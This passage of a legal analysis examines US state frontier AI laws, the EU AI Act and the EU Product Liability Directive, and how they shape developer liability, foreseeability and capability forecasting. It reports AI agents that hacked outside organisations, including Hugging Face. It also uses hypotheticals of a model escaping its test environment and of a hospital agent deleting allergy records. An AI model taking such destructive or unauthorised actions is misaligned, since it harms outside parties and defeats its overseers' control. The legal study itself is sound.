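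The reporting deadlines differ in both length and what starts them. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody there has drawn that conclusion. Under those two laws, a developer therefore can't delay the report by declining to interpret its own logs, though it can still miss the incident entirely if it collects no logs.

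Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In Illinois, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules. The developer must publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days. Illinois and California both require an anonymous channel for employees, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois addition.

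### Published frameworks and the standard of care

All three laws state that they do not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law. A developer can use its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the developer negligent. The tug owner in *Hooper*, for example, lost even though no statute required a radio.

Suppose the company in the cold-storage example had promised in its framework to check the identity of anyone using its model on networks, and then skipped the checks. The firm would argue that the company had itself defined reasonable care. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a suit over a fatal collision with a police car, the Supreme Court of California held that jurors could consider the police department's own driving rules as evidence of what due care required. A framework required by state law is stronger evidence, because the developer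 has a legal duty to follow it. The California and New York legislatures also found that publishing frameworks had become an industry best practice, so a plaintiff could use one company's framework to show which precautions its competitors could have taken.

The developer would answer that its own rules are evidence of reasonable care but don't define it. If they did, a company that promised strict safeguards would face a higher legal standard than one that promised little, and every company would promise less. Courts generally accept this reasoning, which also means that a developer can't lower the standard by publishing a weak framework, since the jury can decide that a reasonable company would have done more.

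California's Civil Code has long made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and the veto of an additional duty for AI developers did not repeal that existing duty. A defence lawyer might also argue that California considered a duty of reasonable care for AI developers and rejected it with the veto, but this is a poor argument because the general duty still applies.

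### Whether breaking the law proves negligence

Courts sometimes treat the violation of a safety statute as proof of breach, a doctrine called negligence *per se*. California courts presume the defendant was careless if the violation caused the injury, the injury resulted from the kind of event the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. Illinois courts treat a violation as rebuttable evidence of negligence, while New York courts can treat it as negligence in itself.

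Many claims based on violations of the frontier AI laws would fail on causation. If a developer publishes its transparency report a week late, the delay is unlikely to have let anyone into a refrigeration system. The plaintiff's case is strongest if the developer broke its own framework by omitting a safeguard that would have stopped the intruder. That omission violates all three laws (in Illinois from 2028) and is directly linked to the injury.

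The developer could still make three arguments in response. The legislature wrote these laws with billion-dollar catastrophes in mind, and the firm lost $50 million. A criminal was directing the model, so the attack may have had meaningful human oversight. The developer also wrote the rule it broke, whereas the doctrine normally depends on a legislature or agency deciding what conduct is safe. The firm could reply that a cyberattack of any size is the kind of event the statute concerns, but a cautious judge would probably side with the developer and let the jury treat the broken promise as ordinary evidence.

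Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly deny any private right of action, while California's law has no comparable clause. Developers will cite those clauses to oppose claims of negligence *per se*. Plaintiffs can answer that they already have a right to sue for negligence and are using the violation only to prove breach. They can add that both laws expressly preserve existing remedies. That answer might succeed if the injuries are on the scale of the statutory definition.

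### Whether a filed assessment proves knowledge

A risk assessment can be strong evidence of what a developer knew. Suppose a company's quarterly summary describes a serious risk that an internal model will escape its test environment and attack other companies. If the model later does so, the summary shows that somebody at the company had identified the danger and thought it serious enough to report to the state. By using the statutory term "catastrophic risk", the company has also arguably described it as foreseeable.

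The company would argue that assessing a risk is different from finding one. The law required the summary, and a conclusion that the risk was very low would help the defence if the tests behind it were sound. An assessment of attacks causing $1 billion of damage is also little evidence of how likely a smaller one is. To apply the Hand formula, a court would still need a probability for the kind of loss that occurred.

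Incident reports create a similar difficulty. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable. A developer that reports such harm may seem to concede that it was foreseeable, so its lawyers will probably deny this in the report. New York's law also states that developers may still blame another person or factor for the harm.

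Plaintiffs could usually obtain these documents. The laws exempt the internal-use summaries and incident reports from public records requests, so the state does not have to release its copies. But they create no privilege for the developer's copies, which a plaintiff can request in discovery. A developer that redacts a published document must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves evidence it might otherwise have deleted under an ordinary records policy.

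The laws affect foreseeability most for weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. Three legislatures have named these dangers, so a large developer can no longer claim that it never considered these general types of harm. For delusions, suicide or bad medical advice, the laws add almost nothing to what a plaintiff could already prove.

### Forecasting and the option of looking less hard

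None of the three laws requires a developer to predict what its next model will be able to do. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computing power, so a planned model isn't covered yet. Developers must describe how they assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how they review those assessments before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. This involves some risk forecasting, because developers have to consider what the model might lead to, but they can do that once the model exists.

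Newsom asked for "trajectory analysis", and the law assigns a modest version of it to the state. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the legal definitions in light of recent developments. A developer can voluntarily promise capability forecasts in its framework, but it can then be fined for not making them, which gives it a reason not to promise them.

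The same incentive applies to testing. Suppose one company promises twelve tests for each new model and runs eleven, while another promises three and runs all three. The first has broken the law and the second has complied, although the first knows more about its model. Illinois's auditors would report the first company's missing test, but the law doesn't require them to decide whether three tests were enough at the second. The phrase "any assessment" has a similar weakness, because a company that rarely assesses internal risks has few summaries to send unless its framework promises more assessments.

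There are limits to this. A company that publishes nothing on a required topic breaks the law, and if it weakens its framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It risks a penalty for a misleading statement if it describes superficial testing as thorough, and its safety staff may report it. Publication also lets a plaintiff's expert compare the company's three tests with the twelve a competitor promised, which is useful evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.

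In many cases, the penalties are too small to change a developer's decision. For example, a developer might save $3.5 million on average by skipping a $5 million test, because victims could rarely prove causation. If its framework promised the test and all three states were certain to impose the maximum fine for a first violation, it would pay $3 million and still save $500,000 on average. For later violations, the fines could total $7 million, which would make testing cheaper. If the framework had never promised the test, skipping it would break none of these laws. SB 1047 would have been harder to avoid this way, because it would have required an assessment before release whatever the company had promised.

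### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that sought to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the department would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the three statutes.

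California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of their own rules. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026).

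If Congress overrides state AI laws, the wording of the federal statute could determine whether an injured person can still sue. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller killed a woman who fell overboard, and her husband sued the engine maker for not fitting a guard. A federal act overrode any state "law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from federal rules, but the US Supreme Court held that this phrase did not cover ordinary injury claims. Another part of the act expressly preserved those claims. In *Riegel*, the medical device case, the statute overrode state "requirements", and the court held that this word did include injury claims.

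If Congress used the narrower wording and preserved injury claims, the cold-storage firm could still sue for negligence. But it would lose the benefit of the state-mandated frameworks and assessments unless the federal law required similar ones. If Congress overrode state "requirements" on AI safety and did not preserve injury claims, even a developer that had predicted the attack in detail could argue that the firm had no claim.

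## European Union law on foreseeable risks and undiscoverable defects

None of the three American state laws requires a developer to predict what its next model will be able to do, but European Union law comes closer. The EU's AI Act covers the largest models while developers are still planning them, and most leading developers have signed a code that calls for estimates of when their models will reach more dangerous capabilities. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if nobody was careless. Under the directive, a developer's own predictions matter much less than whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

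### The AI Act's duties before a model exists

Among general-purpose models, the AI Act places its strictest duties on those with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples that include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

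Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, this one sets no minimum amount of harm and isn't limited to single incidents, so a chatbot that harmed many users separately could in principle fall within it.

Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the condition is met or "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan the computation for a large training run well in advance, so a developer can hardly claim not to have known that it would cross the threshold. But the notice concerns only the amount of computation, which reveals very little about whether the model will be able to break into a network.

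Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use, and report serious incidents. A developer that does no research on the dangers of such a model therefore breaks the law, even if having no record of those dangers might help it in a lawsuit.

### The forecast in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail that Article 55 lacks. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

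In the Code's chapter on safety and security, each signatory agrees to define tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to include at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached, or, in the Code's words, when signatories "reasonably foresee that they will have" such a model. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts produced with other developers. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

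This is a capability forecast, and the company in the cold-storage example would have had to include something like its March prediction in its framework. The wording is also unusually helpful to a plaintiff because the company records what it reasonably foresees, which is close to the test in negligence. An American plaintiff could ask for the document in discovery, but a jury would still need other evidence of how likely anyone was to misuse the ability.

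The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Microsoft also signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to comply with these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and ask it to withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The limit for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million, while the American state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

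The European Commission describes informal technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

In October the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The victims were Hugging Face and three other firms. By late November the Commission had sent both companies questions about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Commission was still assessing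 their replies on 6 December, and that Bloomberg had reported formal proceedings could open that month. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules yet.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that was most active in the Hugging Face intrusion. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, a developer would have to forecast when its models will be able to break into other companies' systems, but might not breach the Act if an unreleased model did so during a test.

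### Liability without fault for software

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so many will rely on the Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products. The new directive lists software as a product, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

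The hospital patient in the earlier example suffered brain damage after an AI agent deleted her allergy records. Under the directive, she has to prove that the agent was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. She doesn't have to prove carelessness, so whether the developer had expected two such deletions a year or 50 doesn't affect this part of her claim.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning after release. Foreseeability here concerns what people will do with the product. In a 2000 case about a baby's sleeping bag whose elastic strap sprang back and hit a child in the eye, an English appeal judge held that it was irrelevant whether the maker knew or ought to have known of the hazard.

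The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Many European countries have had nothing like American discovery. Now, once the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

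The court also presumes that the product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The presumption for obvious malfunctions is close to the rule that Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence, and it would probably cover the deletion of a hospital's allergy records. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused her injury, she has to show only that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but because of them it gains less from leaving its product unstudied than a chemical maker once did.

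The developer also cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the hospital, because a third party's contribution does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. If the model was defective and the defect helped cause the injury, this rule also weakens the argument, common in American cases, that a criminal's misuse relieves the developer of liability.

However, only human beings can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The cold-storage firm therefore could not use it to recover its $50 million, nor could Hugging Face use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers.

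Bad advice may also fall outside EU product liability law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Developers will compare a chatbot's replies to that column. Claimants can answer that the defect is in the software's design rather than in what it says. A court in Florida relied on that distinction when it allowed Megan Garcia's product claims to go ahead.

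### The most advanced accessible knowledge

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. This development-risk defence resembles the American state-of-the-art defence. In a 2004 study for the Commission, the Italian research foundation Fondazione Rosselli described its use in Europe as "still rather limited".

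The main interpretation comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95. The British statute based a company's defence on what a maker of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could avoid liability by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions. The court dismissed the case because the Commission could not cite any British judgment that had misread the directive, but it explained what a manufacturer has to prove.

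The court looks at all scientific and technical knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", and not at industry practice. It presumes that the manufacturer was informed of that knowledge, whatever the company actually knew. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on sale. The judges left national courts to work out what "accessible" means.

Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, had argued that a risk is foreseeable if even one scientist has said the product may be dangerous and manufacturers have a realistic chance of learning of that opinion. He contrasted an American study in an international journal with one by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that never left the region. He thought it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the second study.

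This standard is much harsher than the one Choi describes for American negligence.

The new directive also changes the relevant date. The 1985 version referred only to the time when the product went on sale, and the new one adds the period when the product was "within the manufacturer's control", which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose the hospital agent goes on sale in January 2027, a paper in June shows how to detect this kind of fault, and the patient is injured in September. The defence would survive under the old rule but probably fails under the new one, because the developer could still have updated the agent. The developer might argue that the word "or" between the two periods lets it choose the earlier one, but the added words would then have little effect.

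Updates also limit a different defence, that the product was safe when sold and became defective later. A manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect came from software under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The developer therefore can't avoid liability by proving that the agent worked properly until an April update, though it can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault in that update.

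Individual countries may remove the development-risk defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 directive, and countries can keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be limited to specific categories of product, justified by the public interest and proportionate. A country could try to exclude the defence for frontier AI models. If it succeeded, a developer sued there under the directive could not avoid liability by proving that a defect was undiscoverable.

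### A published paper, a rival's forecast and the developer's own

A scaling paper that anyone can download is accessible, even if nobody at the company has read it. But it defeats the defence only if it would have helped someone discover the defect, and a curve that predicts training error would not help anyone discover that an agent will delete allergy records. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare failures is more likely to defeat the defence, because a developer could adapt it to test the agent. In Europe, the method would count against developers almost as soon as it was published, whereas under Choi's standard it would count against them only once it was in common use.

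A rival's unpublished forecast is probably not accessible. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English High Court case about hepatitis C caught from transfused blood, Mr Justice Burton thought the best example of inaccessible knowledge was unpublished research that one company keeps in its own laboratory. legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reprints part of the judgment. He said the issue did not arise in the case, so this was only a suggestion, and English judgments no longer develop EU law. A rival's forecast would become accessible if the rival published it. If several developers produced a forecast together, as the Code of Practice allows, none of them could convincingly call it inaccessible.

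A developer should not succeed in arguing that a defect it discovered privately was outside the objective state of knowledge. Burton's words, taken literally, do support that argument, since they would also cover a developer's own internal forecast, which the public can't see. The Court of Justice also disregarded what the particular manufacturer actually knew. But if the company found the defect, the defect was discoverable, and the knowledge was accessible to the defendant. The judges made the test objective to stop a manufacturer from relying on its own ignorance, and it would be perverse to excuse one that knew of a defect because no one else did.

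However, forecasting a risk is usually not the same as discovering a defect. The forecast "our next agent may take destructive shortcuts", for example, identifies a risk but doesn't show that the finished agent has this defect. Whether such a forecast defeats the defence depends on how generally the court describes the defect, and national courts have disagreed about that.

The English blood service had known since at least the 1970s that some donations, probably 1% to 3%, carried the infection, but for part of the period it had no test that could identify them. Burton held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can tell which bag is infected. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had likewise rejected the defence for a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack, although the factory carried out seven inspections. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court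 accepted the defence from a blood supplier whose HIV test could not detect a very recent infection.

Burton's approach would be harsh on AI developers, because they all know that agents occasionally do destructive things nobody asked for. If that general knowledge is enough, the hospital patient wins despite the developer's 20,000 clean tests, and a forecast adds almost nothing to her case. Under the Amsterdam approach, the developer is not liable if no accessible method would have revealed the fault in this agent. Better forecasting would then widen liability, because each new published method would make more faults discoverable.

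Under either approach, a developer that skips an available test is no better off than one that runs it. In the sleeping-bag case, the judges rejected the defence because a simple test would have revealed the hazard when the product went on sale. The industry as a whole could still benefit from publishing less, because methods kept inside companies may not count as accessible. The New Jersey judges in *Beshada* had a similar worry about asbestos makers that neglected research.

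### Claims that still depend on fault

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

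The cold-storage firm would have to sue under national fault law, which the Product Liability Directive leaves in place. In Germany, for example, it would have to show that the developer had carelessly damaged its property, and the March prediction would help in much the same way as in California. The firm might also argue that the developer broke a law meant to protect firms like it, but it is unclear whether German courts would treat Article 55 of the AI Act as such a law.

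The directive would not give the firm a right to see the prediction, because its new disclosure rules cover only claims for defective products. The hospital patient can use those rules to demand the developer's documents, even though the patient can win without proving what the developer foresaw. The firm has to prove fault but must rely on whatever access national law allows.

### How a developer words its forecast

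A company that signs the Code can no longer avoid creating evidence by not forecasting. But it defines its own tiers and can choose how wide a range of dates to give.

Suppose the company in the cold-storage example privately thinks there is an 80% chance that its June model will be able to break into networks. In March it tells the AI Office only that it expects to reach that tier within the next 30 months. If every date in that period is equally likely, the chance of reaching it by June is 10%.

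| Forecast | Chance of the ability by June | Chance of an intrusion (P) | Expected loss (P × L) | Are the $400,000 checks required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimate | 80% | 2% | $1 million | Yes |
| Estimate sent to the AI Office | 10% | 0.25% | $125,000 | No |

The vague forecast would not protect the company if an email containing the 80% figure came to light, and the forecast would then look like concealment. The company also has to justify its estimate, and the AI Office can ask for the test results behind it and fine a developer that gives misleading information in response. A company runs less risk if its researchers never worked out the 80% figure. It could do just enough research to support a wide range honestly. Requiring a forecast therefore removes the incentive to do no research, but companies still have a reason to keep their research shallow and their forecasts vague.

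The AI Office could reduce that incentive by checking old forecasts against what happened. If a developer put the chance of reaching a tier at 10% on five separate occasions and reached it on four of them, the record would be very hard to excuse. If the forecasts were honest and independent, a result that bad would occur less than once in 2,000 times. But the Code lets developers give a range instead of a probability, and a range of 30 months is much harder to prove wrong. The office would learn more by asking for the probability of reaching each tier within six months.
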